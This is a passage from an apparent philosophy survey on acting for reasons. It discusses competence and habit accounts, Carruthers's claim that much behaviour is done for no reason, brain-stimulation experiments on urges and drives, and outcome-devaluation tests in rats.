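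Cunningham argues that a reliable disposition still leaves room for luck. In one example, Daisy hears her housemate John cry out in pain and goes upstairs to help. She doesn't know that John is a masochist who is enjoying himself, so his pain gives her no reason to help. Another housemate, Tom, knows she is on her way and, as a joke, shoots John with a pellet gun, causing him pain he doesn't want. Daisy has a reliable disposition to help people in pain, and there is now a reason to help John, but her action fits that reason only by luck. Cunningham's solution is to require know-how that people manifest only when they succeed. He thinks it would be odd to say that a pianist manifested her knowledge of how to play a fugue if she failed to play it.

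This view may be right about good reasons, but people also act for reasons when they are mistaken. Daisy went upstairs because she thought John needed help, and this was her motivating reason both before and after Tom fired the gun. Likewise, the woman who takes a mouthful of salt water has the same motivating reason as she would if the water were fresh. An account of how people succeed in responding to normative reasons doesn't by itself explain what the two cases have in common.

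Calling an action the manifestation of a competence also may not tell us much. A reviewer of Mantel's *Determined by Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that a disposition to do what reasons favour is too close to what it is supposed to explain, and asks why someone couldn't act for a certain kind of reason just once, without any lasting disposition. Mantel answers that the disposition may exist but nearly always give way to stronger ones. Arpaly describes someone who might fit this answer. A charity rings on a Sunday morning, and the woman who answers thinks "Oh, why not?" and donates, but only because her credit card is near the bed. Arpaly sees no reason to doubt that she acts for moral reasons, though her concern is shallow.

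Mantel denies that her account requires a belief to cause the motivation, because a competence can respond instead to a reliable sign that the person has the belief. In his review, *Susanne Mantel's Determined by Reasons*, Cunningham objects with the case of Cassidy, who is so ashamed of breaking promises that she represses her belief whenever she has made one. She has learned from her analyst that each repressed belief makes her right eye twitch. One day her eye twitches, she sees a lunch date in her diary, works out that she must believe she promised to go, and goes. Cunningham doubts that her promise is the reason she responds to, since she can't use the repressed belief in her reasoning. He concludes that the belief itself must trigger the motivation, which would remove Mantel's reason for denying that her account is causal. If he is right, competence accounts look like improvements to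 Davidson's theory that say more about how a desire and a belief must lead to an action. They don't give us an independent way to find out which of two motives someone acted on.

### Habits and freedom

If acting for a reason requires only the right sort of responsiveness, then people can act for reasons even when they act out of habit. Bill Pollard argues that habitual actions can be rational even though people perform them automatically. He thinks people control their habits by being able to intervene. Someone who changes gear without thinking can stop when the lever sticks, and this ability is part of her control even when she doesn't need to use it.

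Di Nucci (2013), in *Mindlessness*, goes further and argues that people who act from habit or skill are free and fully rational even when they neither deliberate nor are aware of what they are doing. He draws on experiments by Sian Beilock and colleagues with expert and novice golfers. Under time pressure, the experts did better and the novices did worse. In a related study, the golfers either concentrated on their swing or counted tones from a recorder. Concentrating on the swing helped the novices but made the experts play worse. Di Nucci compares this effect on the experts to looking at your feet on a familiar staircase, or thinking about your PIN before you type it.

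These results are strong evidence against the idea that skilled people do well because they think about each movement, but weaker evidence that responding to reasons is enough to count as acting for them. The golfers knew that they were playing golf and what they were trying to do, so anyone who thinks acting for a reason requires that kind of awareness can accept the findings. Performing well without thinking also doesn't show that the golfers made each adjustment of the club for a reason.

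Habitual actions might also be free without being responses to reasons. In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) describes Chris, who arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked. He is proud of his body and sees no benefit in staying covered, but he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. Owens holds that Chris does this intentionally and freely, though he sees no reason for it. Chris is free because he can ask whether the habit is a good one to have, and his answer can determine whether he keeps acting on it. Owens could say something similar about the woman if she habitually sips from any glass within reach. She might drink freely because she can judge the habit and give it up, even if nothing about this particular glass of water was her reason for drinking from it.

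## The view that much undeliberated behaviour is done for no reason

Owens holds that Chris keeps his trunks on intentionally even though he sees no reason to. Peter Carruthers agrees that people do many things for no reason, but he doesn't count these actions as intentional. In *Explaining our Actions* (2025), he calls an action intentional only if the agent selects it in light of her beliefs and desires. He argues that people perform some actions without selecting them, including habits, fast skilled movements and actions that emotions cause directly.

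### Coffee, a tennis serve and a bear

In *Illusions of Intentionality*, Carruthers (2025) describes a man who stumbles into his kitchen every morning, takes down the coffee pot and grinder, and gets the beans from the cupboard. While he was forming the habit, he did these things because he wanted coffee and knew that he had to grind the beans first. Now, just coming into the kitchen sets off the sequence. If someone asks why he is grinding beans, he will say that he wants coffee. Carruthers thinks this answer is false, because the man had no goal of making coffee in mind, "either consciously or unconsciously". People notice such habits only when they go wrong. For example, someone goes into the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to fetch nail scissors, switches on the light and finds himself brushing his teeth, as he does before bed.

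The bathroom example is persuasive because the man had a different goal and no reason to brush his teeth just then. It is weaker evidence about the coffee, because on an ordinary morning habit and the desire for coffee would lead to the same movements. We can't tell from a slip in the bathroom which of them caused the movements in the kitchen. Carruthers needs evidence that the desire played no causal role, and psychologists look for such evidence by making a reward unattractive and checking whether people still pursue it.

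The tennis example depends on timing. In men's professional tennis, a first serve often travels at more than 125 miles per hour. The court is 78 feet long, so if the receiver stands 12 feet behind the baseline, the ball reaches him in about half a second. Carruthers says what people see takes almost that long to become conscious. A faster visual pathway, the dorsal stream, guides movement before conscious experience arises. The receiver therefore picks a forehand or a backhand, and makes most of the stroke, before he consciously sees how the ball is moving. Afterwards he says he saw heavy topspin coming to his backhand and decided to hit the ball cross-court.

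The half-second is a slight underestimate, because the air and the bounce slow the ball down. A more serious problem is that the player could have had a reason without consciously deciding anything. Carruthers says the player's explanation is false if "see" and "decide" refer to conscious seeing and deciding, but Davidson, Arpaly and Railton don't think acting for a reason requires either. They could say that the player hit a backhand because the ball was coming to his backhand side. To rule this out, Carruthers relies on the further claim that a trained sensorimotor system produces the stroke independently of the processes by which people make decisions.

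In the third example, a bear suddenly emerges from behind a bush, and a hiker panics and runs. Korsgaard's hiker could ask whether to act on the pull to run, but this one is already running. On Carruthers's account, an emotion begins with an unconscious appraisal of what an event means for the person. The appraisal produces bodily arousal, a sense of the event as good or bad, and an urge to move, all in parallel. The urge leads to movement unless something inhibits it, and a strong urge can make the person move too quickly to control it. If the hiker later says that he was desperate to get to safety, Carruthers thinks he is describing a goal that played no part in his running.

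In *The power of goal-directed processes*, Moors, Boddez and De Houwer propose instead that goal-directed processes are the default in human action and can also produce the tendencies to act that we associate with emotions. If so, the hiker may have run in order to get away, even without time to think. One could test this with hikers who know the usual advice never to run from a bear, since running may make it give chase. If they ran anyway, this knowledge would not have guided them, as Carruthers would expect. If they tended to back away slowly even when startled, his account would look less plausible.

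### Why people see goals everywhere

Carruthers thinks people so readily cite goals they didn't have because the faculty they use to work out what others believe and want operates automatically, and they also apply it to themselves. When the man notices that he is grinding beans, he assumes he wants coffee, much as a guest watching him would. Carruthers calls the result an "illusion of intentionality". He thinks it has kept philosophers from noticing how much behaviour their theories leave out.

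People do seem to underrate their habits. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied everyday coffee drinking among 112 American college students. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, participants said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in getting them to drink coffee. When the researchers tracked them for a week, they found that habit influenced them as strongly as tiredness did. But tiredness did influence them, so a student who said "I was tired" may well have been giving part of the truth. Likewise, if people automatically see goals in their own behaviour, they will see them whether or not the goals are there.

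Carruthers thinks actions done for no reason are no less the person's own. In *Which actions?*, he accepts that people who act after long reflection draw on more of their beliefs and values, and that it makes sense to hold them especially responsible for those actions. But people also do many things spontaneously that are unquestionably their own, and he thinks skilled and emotional actions express the agent just as much. On this view, the passer-by who snatches a child back from the kerb could deserve praise even if he did it for no reason. Carruthers also rejects the idea that philosophers should concentrate on reasons because acting for them is distinctively human. He considers learning new skills through practice at least as distinctive, and argues that hunter-gatherers spread into so many habitats mainly by accumulating knowledge and skills.

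The philosopher David Chan had already argued that some actions, which he calls non-intentional, are neither intentional nor unintentional. When Davidson flips the switch, he alerts the prowler unintentionally while doing something else for a reason. Chan thinks that mannerisms and habitual actions are different, because the agent isn't acting for a reason. A lecturer who tugs her ear while she thinks isn't trying to achieve anything by it, and the tugging isn't a side effect of something she is trying to achieve. Unlike Hursthouse, who says that people kick tables intentionally but for no reason, Chan can still hold that people act intentionally only when they act for reasons.

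Chan's category suits mannerisms better than habits. Owens also regards idle tongue movements as non-intentional, but he points out that people can make choices out of habit. Members of a university department might worry about getting into the habit of appointing their own graduates. They worry that they will stop considering anyone else, not that they will appoint their graduates absent-mindedly. They may still make each appointment intentionally.

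### Borg's defence of the everyday view

Borg (2024), in *Acting for Reasons*, defends the view that people typically do what they do for the reasons they have. She doesn't claim that they always do, or that they always respond to reasons well. In an interview with Bruno Mölder, *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures* (2025), she says the view is worth keeping partly because it helps people predict one another. In an example from Jerry Fodor, a lecturer says over the phone that she will be on the three o'clock flight next Thursday, and because of that call her host meets her at the airport. Borg also thinks it would be hard to make sense of praise, blame or responsibility if people didn't respond to reasons.

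These considerations are weak objections to Carruthers's examples. The lecturer planned her flight, but players don't plan a backhand a week ahead. We can also predict habits without knowing what anyone wants, as anyone who has lived with the man who makes coffee can predict what he will do when he comes downstairs. If we need reasons to make sense of responsibility, that may explain why we want people to have them, but it isn't evidence that this man has one.

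Borg's *In Defence of Individual Rationality* (2022) argues more directly against dividing the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, logical one, as many psychologists do. She argues that nothing distinguishes the two in the way the theory needs. People can add 15 and 5 quickly and effortlessly, so logical thinking isn't always slow or hard. Mental shortcuts, such as taking blurry objects to be far away, are rules too. She also argues that a rational decision need only be good enough, and that people can make one after considering only some of the evidence.

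This is a good argument against anyone who infers from the speed of an action that the agent had no reason for it. But Carruthers, whose 2017 paper Borg cites in a footnote to the argument, also appeals to particular mechanisms, such as the dorsal stream. Borg's defence of shortcuts raises a further problem about habits. She tells Mölder that shortcuts can be rational because people who use them look at some evidence, but that they would be "genuinely irrational" if they were habits people followed without taking account of reasons. She therefore needs to show that people take account of reasons when they act from habit.

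In a 2026 talk at the University of York, *Twitches, Fidgets, Habits, Skills*, Borg argued that the case against the everyday view assumes two encapsulated systems, one for thought and one for action, and that we should resist this picture. An encapsulated system cannot draw on what the person knows or wants more generally. Her view gets some support from tennis, where a receiver who knows that his opponent serves wide on important points can lean that way in advance, and may block the ball instead of swinging if his wrist hurts. Carruthers could answer that these beliefs prepare the system before the serve, and that it then runs by itself. Even then, the player's beliefs have influenced a stroke that he makes too quickly to think about.

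How much everyday behaviour this dispute affects depends on what habits do. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia about their current behaviour six times a day for a week. They distinguished habits that prompt people to do something from habits that help them do it smoothly. By participants' reports, habit prompted 65 per cent of their behaviours and helped them carry out 88 per cent smoothly, and 76 per cent were in line with their intentions. So at least 41 per cent were both prompted by habit and in line with an intention. Borg could take this to mean that habits usually serve people's intentions. Carruthers could reply that habit would have prompted the behaviour anyway, or that people attributed the intention to it only when the researchers asked.

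### Inherited reasons, standing intentions and readiness to stop

The coffee maker may still act for the reason he had when he formed the habit, but Owens shows that this can't be true of all habits. He compares habits with policies. A woman whose policy is to run every day in order to live longer can keep to it without recalling why she adopted it. If she learns that running is likely to give her a seizure, the policy no longer makes sense of her running. A habit, by contrast, may have no single reason behind it. In Owens's example, someone goes for a walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to take his mind off work and on Wednesday to get away from a family row. By Friday he is in the habit of walking every day, though it may be raining and his family may be getting along.

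The man making coffee had the same reason every morning, so he seems a better candidate for someone who acts for a reason. But his reason for grinding beans may be only part of the history of the movement. Suppose an electrician moves the man's kitchen light switch, and for weeks afterwards the man still reaches for the bare wall. He formed the habit because the switch used to be there. This explains why he reaches for the wall, but it can't be the consideration he is acting on, since he knows the switch has moved. If the same process guided his hand before the switch moved, his original reason was only part of the history of that movement then too.

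A standing intention, such as the tennis player's intention to win the match, is more promising because the agent has it when he acts. Carruthers accepts that an active intention influences even the details of how people move. A player who had decided to lose on purpose could let the serve go past him. So it is plausible that the receiver returned the ball in order to win the point, even if he had no reason for hitting it cross-court rather than down the line.

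However, a standing intention must guide the action, not merely fit it. The man in the bathroom presumably intends to look after his teeth, but that isn't why he was brushing them in the middle of the afternoon.

The third reply appeals to Pollard's idea that people control their habits because they can intervene in them. If the man making coffee finds no beans in the cupboard, he will stop and look for some. But someone can control what he is doing without having a reason for it. The man who went to the bathroom for the scissors would have stopped brushing his teeth at once if his toothbrush had been missing, but he didn't stop when there was no point in brushing. We would have better evidence that the man making coffee acts for a reason if he walked past the grinder on mornings when someone had already brought him a cup.

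Hornett, in *The Force of Habit*, looks for the reason in the habit itself. He thinks people experience the pull of a habit as a feeling of familiarity, which reveals a reason to do the usual thing. This seems right about a customer who takes her usual café table because she feels at home there. Owens would reply that if she treats its being her usual table as a point in its favour, she isn't acting out of habit. It is also hard to see how familiarity could have been a reason for the man in the bathroom, who didn't notice what he was doing until he was halfway through.

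### The verdict on the drinking

The woman with the glass had plenty of time and was not overcome by emotion, but she may have been acting from habit. In *Affect-Caused Action* (2025), a chapter of his book, Carruthers also includes actions that desires cause directly, so he could instead say that her thirst moved her hand without her selecting drinking as a way to relieve it. On either account, she drank for no reason, though the action was still hers. Borg could answer that the woman drank because she was thirsty and saw that there was water in front of her, and that she did not need to consider anything else.

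Borg's answer is more plausible if the woman's thirst made her drink because there was water to relieve it. Carruthers makes a good case that people sometimes carry out a whole routine for no reason, but the woman's lack of deliberation and ease of movement don't show that she did so here. In *Habits, Skills, and Know-How* (2025), he counts many speech acts among the fast skilled actions that the belief-desire model leaves out, so on his view she may also have said some things about her sister's house for no reason. But if she described the wallpaper to make her friend laugh, she had a reason for describing it, even if the words came to her without deliberation. She could have drunk for a reason in the same way.

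## Whether an urge produced by brain stimulation can be the agent's reason

Suppose a surgeon had made the woman with the glass thirsty by switching on an electrode in her brain, although she wasn't short of water. She notices the glass, drinks and goes on talking, as before. Some people will say she still drank because she was thirsty, and others that the surgeon made her drink, much as if he had lifted her arm.

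Experiments with brain stimulation have come close to this case. Surgeons have produced movements, urges to move and a feeling of determination in people, and physiologists have made animals eat and drink. How relevant each result is to the woman's case depends on whether the current produced a movement or a motive.

### From movements to urges

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on epilepsy patients in Montreal while they were awake, and stimulated their brains to find out which areas to spare. Stimulating the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles, sometimes made a patient's hand move. When he asked about it, patients said that he had moved the hand and they hadn't. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes the same reaction to stimulation of this area, but adds that stimulating areas further forward has produced some movements that patients accepted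 as their own. None of the views discussed so far implies that Penfield's patients moved their hands for a reason, because the current produced the movement without involving anything they wanted.

The supplementary motor area, one of the areas further forward, lies where the two halves of the brain face each other and helps to prepare movements. In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) tested this region in 13 epilepsy patients. While a patient named pictures on cards, the researchers passed a current between neighbouring electrodes for up to five seconds. They started low and raised the current in steps of 0.5 or 1 milliamp, to 10 milliamps at most. They got a response at 129 of 299 sites, usually a visible movement. But at 15 sites, four patients felt an urge to move or a sense that a movement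 was about to happen.

In one woman, the current seems to have caused urges and movements separately. At one site, she felt a "need to do something with right hand" at 4 milliamps and her arm made a pushing movement at 5, as though the urge were the beginning of a movement that a little more current completes. But at a second site, 4 milliamps gave her an urge to move her right leg inward and 5 milliamps turned her right shoulder, so she wasn't doing what she had just felt an urge to do. At a third, she kept reporting urges to move parts of her right arm as the researchers raised the current from 4 to 10 milliamps, though her elbow never did more than bend slightly.

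These patients therefore aren't a clear case of someone acting on an implanted urge. Either they felt an urge and stayed mostly still, or the current moved them. Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, describes the urges as "irrepressible", and *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* calls them uncontrollable. But the patients often felt the urges without moving, and Fried and colleagues don't describe asking anyone to resist. They could have learned more by telling the woman she was free to move if she liked and, if she did, asking her why.

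Other teams have seldom seen such urges. According to Gilron, Simon and Mukamel, in *Neural correlates of intention*, a 1994 study by Lim and colleagues found them occasionally among 15 patients, and in those cases a stronger current always produced a movement. Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 452 stimulations in 38 patients and found only two urges without movement. They think theories of voluntary action have made far too much of the effect. Their clinicians asked patients after each stimulation to describe anything they had noticed, so probably few urges went unreported. But they stimulated a wider area and never used more than 7 milliamps. Fried's team also thought that urges often appear only at currents just below the one that moves the limb, which makes them easy to miss. The effect is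 probably real but rare.

### Wanting to move, and believing one has moved

Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported something closer to an intention in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009). They stimulated the brains of seven patients during operations to remove tumours. According to BPS Research Digest, three were stimulated in the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, and four in the premotor cortex, nearer the front. Stimulating the right lower parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left lower parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk.

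Discover's *Found a Part of the Brain That Makes You Want to Move* reports that when a researcher asked a 76-year-old man whether he had moved, he said, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" one of them asked. Patients stimulated in the premotor cortex, however, moved without intending to. One bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and turned his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything.

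Yong reports that the parietal patients used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting, and didn't feel that anything outside them was compelling them to move. However, three patients are too few to support a strong conclusion. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* describes an experiment in which magnetic pulses over the parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement. The researchers mostly aimed at a different spot, used much shorter bursts and weren't asking about intentions, so this isn't a failed replication. But they point out that one of Desmurget's patients had a tumour near the stimulated site, which might have changed how that part of the brain was organised. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* suggests that patients falsely believed they had moved because the stronger current also activated connected areas.

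*Free will debates* also objects that nobody checked whether the patients could tell an evoked intention from one of their own. Mazurek and Schieber (2019), in *How is electrical stimulation of the brain experienced*, find the same gap in stimulation research generally. Researchers record what moved or what the patient felt, but often overlook whether the patient experienced a movement as intended.

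It is also doubtful that these patients had intentions. The man who wanted to roll his tongue hadn't settled on rolling it, and he didn't roll it. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, point out that when little is at stake, people may respond to an urge by forming an intention to act on it. If the man had gone on to roll his tongue in this way, he would have formed the intention himself in response to an urge produced by the electrode.

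### A feeling of determination

In 2013, Parvizi and colleagues produced a less specific motive in two epilepsy patients at Stanford by stimulating part of the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain that researchers associate with emotion and decision making. According to The Conversation's *If at first you don't succeed*, both patients felt anxious but also determined to overcome the anxiety. HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?* reports that their hearts beat faster and that they felt physical sensations in the chest and neck. Stimulation only 5 millimetres away had no such effect, and neither did pretend stimulation, so the patients weren't just feeling what they expected to feel.

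William Seeley, a neurologist who studies the network that includes this region, said in Quanta Magazine's *Inside the Brain's Salience Network, the Will to Press On* (2013) that the patients had "a sense of the need to act, the need to endure". But a need to act isn't a need to do anything in particular, and patients in hospital beds had little to endure except the anxiety that came with the feeling. If the current had been on while one of them was stuck on a crossword, he might have persisted. His reason for writing in an answer would still have come from the clue, and the current would explain only why he kept trying.

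An outside researcher interviewed by National Geographic thought the patients' reports matched his theory that the region weighs how much effort a task deserves, but he urged caution about the findings. Stimulating this part of the brain doesn't always have the effect those patients reported. In *Switch-Off response to mid-cingulate cortex stimulation*, a 2025 case report, stimulation repeatedly made a patient stop moving and become less alert.

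### Rats that ate, drank or gnawed

Animal experiments come closer to the case of the thirsty woman, because the animals acted on the motive that the current gave them. By the 1950s, physiologists knew that current in the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, could make a well-fed rat eat. The psychologist Neal Miller took this to show that the current made the rat hungry. *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat* (Chisholm, 1971) collects the evidence for his view. When the current came on, rats that were full but slightly thirsty left a drinking tube and did something they had learned to do for food. Other rats learned a new route through a maze to reach food under stimulation. Rats also tolerated more quinine, which is bitter, in their milk when the current was stronger, as they do when they have gone longer without food. None of this looks like a chewing reflex, and *Organization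 of Eating and Drinking Sites in the Lateral Hypothalamus* (Wise, 1969) likewise concludes that the stimulation affected motivation and did not directly control movement.

Elliot Valenstein and his colleagues then gave stimulated rats a choice of food pellets, a water bottle and a wooden wedge. In *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus* (1968), they reported that a rat might eat consistently under stimulation and later drink or gnaw just as consistently. As Chisholm describes it, they took away whatever the rat had been using and left the current unchanged. A rat that had been eating turned to the water or the wood. If the current had only made it hungry, we would expect it to look for the missing food.

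Valenstein concluded that the current made rats do whatever they were most disposed to do in that setting. Chisholm objects that this explanation is circular, since the only evidence that a rat is most disposed to do something is that it does it. In *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation*, Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970) argued more modestly that the hypothalamus is less specialised than people had assumed, and that stimulated eating and drinking differ from natural eating and drinking. Experience also affects the response. Some rats did nothing in particular until they had spent whole nights receiving 30 seconds of current every five minutes, and rats that had used one object for a long time were slower to switch to another.

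Devor, Wise and colleagues restored some support for definite drives in *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, a study of 17 rats that both ate and drank under stimulation. Giving the rats food reduced only their eating, and giving them water reduced only their drinking. These results are compatible with Valenstein's. An electrode excites many kinds of cell at once, so the current may have caused both hunger and thirst, and the surroundings may have determined which one the rat acted on. That explains the switch from food to water better than the switch to wood.

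The rats would also press a bar to turn the current on, which is another reason to doubt that it simply made them hungry, since it isn't obvious why an animal would work to become hungry. Chisholm found that rats pressed more when the food, water or wood was available, which suggests that eating, drinking or gnawing was itself part of the reward. The current could also be rewarding without any of these. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats that can stimulate a nearby bundle of fibres may keep pressing for 24 hours or more, until they collapse from exhaustion.

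More recent experiments avoid some of these problems by activating one type of cell at a time. AgRP neurons are a small group of hypothalamic cells that become active when an animal needs food. In 2011, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson altered these cells in mice so that light would activate them. When they turned on the light, well-fed mice began eating within minutes, without training. In 2015, Betley and colleagues found that mice came to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while the cells were active. This avoidance, unlike pressing a bar for more stimulation, is what we would expect if the cells produce something like the discomfort of hunger.

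When Dietrich and colleagues, also in 2015, activated the cells without food present, the mice searched and repeated certain movements over and over. They stopped once they could eat, whereas Valenstein's rats seemed to accept wood in place of food. Not every cell that promotes eating works this way. In *Brain Cells Behind Overeating*, Azvolinsky describes other hypothalamic neurons in mice that prompt eating for pleasure and are probably not needed for eating to survive.

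### What the five views say about an implanted thirst

Suppose the surgeon could make the woman thirsty as precisely as these researchers made mice hungry. Davidson would say that she drank for a reason, provided her thirst and her belief about the glass caused her to drink in the right way. He sets no condition on how people come by their desires. He could say the same if the patient who felt an urge to move her leg inward had moved it because of the urge. Quinn would ask what good she saw in moving her leg. A persistent urge can be uncomfortable, and her reason might be that moving the leg would relieve it, as scratching relieves an itch.

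The woman passes Anscombe's test as easily as she did when her thirst was natural. The premotor patient fails it because he didn't know that his arm was moving. The man who asked "What did I say?" believed that he had talked, but people who talk intentionally don't usually need to ask what they said. Even in his own mind, he seems to have known about his talking only as a bystander might.

On Korsgaard's view, it would matter whether the person could step back from the urge. The patients who described their urges to the researchers had already done so. If one of them had then thought that there was no harm in moving her leg, and moved it, she would have endorsed the urge and made it her reason. The woman who drank from her glass in mid-sentence didn't endorse her urge, but she didn't endorse her thirst when it was natural either. On the versions of the view that escape the regress, she drank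 for a reason in either case only if some sense that drinking was reasonable helped to cause her to drink. A rat presumably has no such sense, whether its hunger is natural or produced by stimulation.

Those who think that responding to reasons is enough would have to ask again what the woman would do if the facts about the glass were different. The evidence from animals is mixed. Some stimulated rats preferred sweet drinks to bitter ones and ate less once they had been fed, so the current hadn't made them indifferent to what they consumed. But a rat that gnaws wood when its food is gone isn't responding to anything about wood that makes it a good substitute for food. If the woman would have chewed her napkin just as eagerly had there been no glass, it is hard to believe that she drank because water relieves thirst.

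Carruthers could say that the implanted thirst moved her hand directly, so she drank for no reason. He could say the same about natural thirst, so it makes no difference to his argument that an electrode caused hers. On all five views, whether she drank for a reason depends on what the current produced and how that led her to drink, not on who switched it on.

### Whether it matters where the thirst came from

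Nobody chooses to be thirsty in the ordinary way either, though many people will still feel that the surgeon's involvement matters. A salty lunch raises the level of salt in the blood, and cells in the brain respond to it. If a nurse had produced the same effect with a salty drip, without telling the woman, someone else would have caused her thirst by a medical procedure, but it would still be natural to say that she drank because she was thirsty. The surgeon only intervenes later in the same process.

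When the thirst comes from the electrode, her body doesn't need the water, which affects what normative reasons she has. Drinking will relieve her thirst but do her little other good, and if she thinks she is dehydrated, she is mistaken, like the man with petrol in his glass. But people can act for mistaken reasons, as Othello did. Finding out about the electrode might change what she does, because she could ask the surgeon to switch it off instead of drinking. That would be a sensible response to new information, and it wouldn't show that she had no reason for drinking before she knew.

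Pineda-Oliva thinks Quinn's radio man differs from a birdwatcher because he acquired his desire in a strange way. But if he had been born with it, as people are born liking sweet things, he still couldn't say what was good about turning on a radio, and he would be almost as puzzling. The woman's thirst has a much stranger origin, but it fits with the rest of her mind. She knows what water does for thirst, she expects to enjoy it, and she can wait until her friend has finished a story. If her thirst can give her a reason and his urge can't, the explanation is more likely to lie in how each motive fits with the rest of the person's mind than in where it came from.

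If a surgeon turned up the current to an electrode in a patient's brain every time she put down her glass, she might go on drinking long after she wanted to stop. How much she drank would then depend on his decisions, not on whether she thought she had had enough. That would be a good reason to say he was controlling her. But a nurse could do the same thing without touching her brain, by repeatedly adding salt to her drip, and a surgeon who used the electrode once and then left the room would not be controlling her in this way.

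The origin of an urge may matter more to whether the agent is responsible than to whether she acted for a reason. Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires that the mechanism behind an action respond to reasons and be the agent's own, which depends partly on how the agent came to have it. They add this second condition partly to deal with cases where someone has secretly implanted a person's motives. Suppose the woman's doctor had forbidden her to drink before an operation, and a prankster switched on the electrode. We would blame her less for drinking, perhaps not at all. But she can lack full responsibility and still have acted for a reason, like the four-year-old who hides a broken plate. Her excuse would be that the prankster had made her unbearably thirsty, not that he had lifted her arm, so she would still be admitting that she drank to relieve her thirst.

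## Whether behaviour changes when its outcome loses its value

A rat that eats under hypothalamic stimulation may gnaw wood when its food is gone, which makes it doubtful that the rat was eating to relieve hunger. Psychologists can test more precisely whether an animal is acting to get something by making that thing unattractive and seeing whether the animal keeps working for it.

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), defend two conditions they set in 1990 that an animal's behaviour must meet to be explained by a belief and a desire. The behaviour must depend on the link between the action and its outcome. If a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food, it should press less once food comes just as often without pressing. The behaviour must also depend on the outcome's current value to the animal, so the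 rat should press less once it no longer wants the food. Psychologists call behaviour that meets both conditions goal-directed.

A rat with such a belief and desire would have something very like what Davidson calls a primary reason. Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs, but someone can accept his account of reasons without sharing that view.

### Chicks, pigeons and the link between action and outcome

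Animals often seem to act on a belief when they aren't doing so. Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away when they approached it and came closer when they backed off, and they kept running after it. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still have believed that approaching the bowl was the way to get food, since they succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

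Heyes and Dickinson answer with the example of a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because food had always followed the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It eventually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but the pigeon started pecking again when it got this food.

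In natural surroundings, pecking at things that go with food usually produces food, so the pigeon's behaviour would look sensible there. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that we can tell whether an animal is acting on a belief only by putting it where its behaviour no longer has its usual results. Rats do better than the pigeon. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, they press a lever less once experimenters give them the same food whether or not they press.

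### Pressing a lever for food that has become disgusting

Christopher Adams and Dickinson developed outcome devaluation, the standard test of whether behaviour depends on the value of its outcome. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with the rat away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses when no pellets are delivered.

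The experimenters withhold the pellets because the rat could otherwise learn from them. If each press produced something disgusting, the rat would soon stop pressing, even if it had never expected anything from the lever. Without pellets, pressing has the same result for every rat. If the rats that felt sick press less than the others, they must be combining two things they learned separately: that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting.

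Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less for devalued food after 100 rewarded presses, but not after 500. Researchers at Cardiff University later found the same difference within individual rats. Each rat pressed one lever for food pellets in one chamber and a different lever for sugar solution in a second chamber. By the end of training, each rat had earned about 500 rewards in one chamber and 50 in the other. The researchers then gave it free access to one of the rewards for an hour and tested it on both levers for 15 minutes each.

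Undamaged rats pressed the lever they had used less often at a lower rate after filling up on its reward than after filling up on the other lever's reward. Which reward they had just had made no difference to how much they pressed the lever they had used more. Psychologists call this second kind of pressing a habit. We therefore can't simply ask whether rats act on beliefs and desires, because the same rat may do so at one lever and not at another.

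Heyes and Dickinson warn that a rat can also fail the test because the experimenter hasn't changed what it wants. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes rats that learned, while hungry, to get pellets by one action and sugar solution by another. When experimenters made the rats thirsty instead, they favoured the action that had produced the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Similarly, rats that had learned to press for food while hungry pressed less when full only after they had eaten the food while full.

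A drive such as thirst therefore doesn't immediately change what a rat will work for. The rat first has to learn how valuable the sugar solution is to a thirsty animal, and until then it has the drive without the corresponding desire. People have usually learned this about water long ago, so it is hard to separate thirst from the desire for water in the woman with the glass.

### Damage that removes goals or habits

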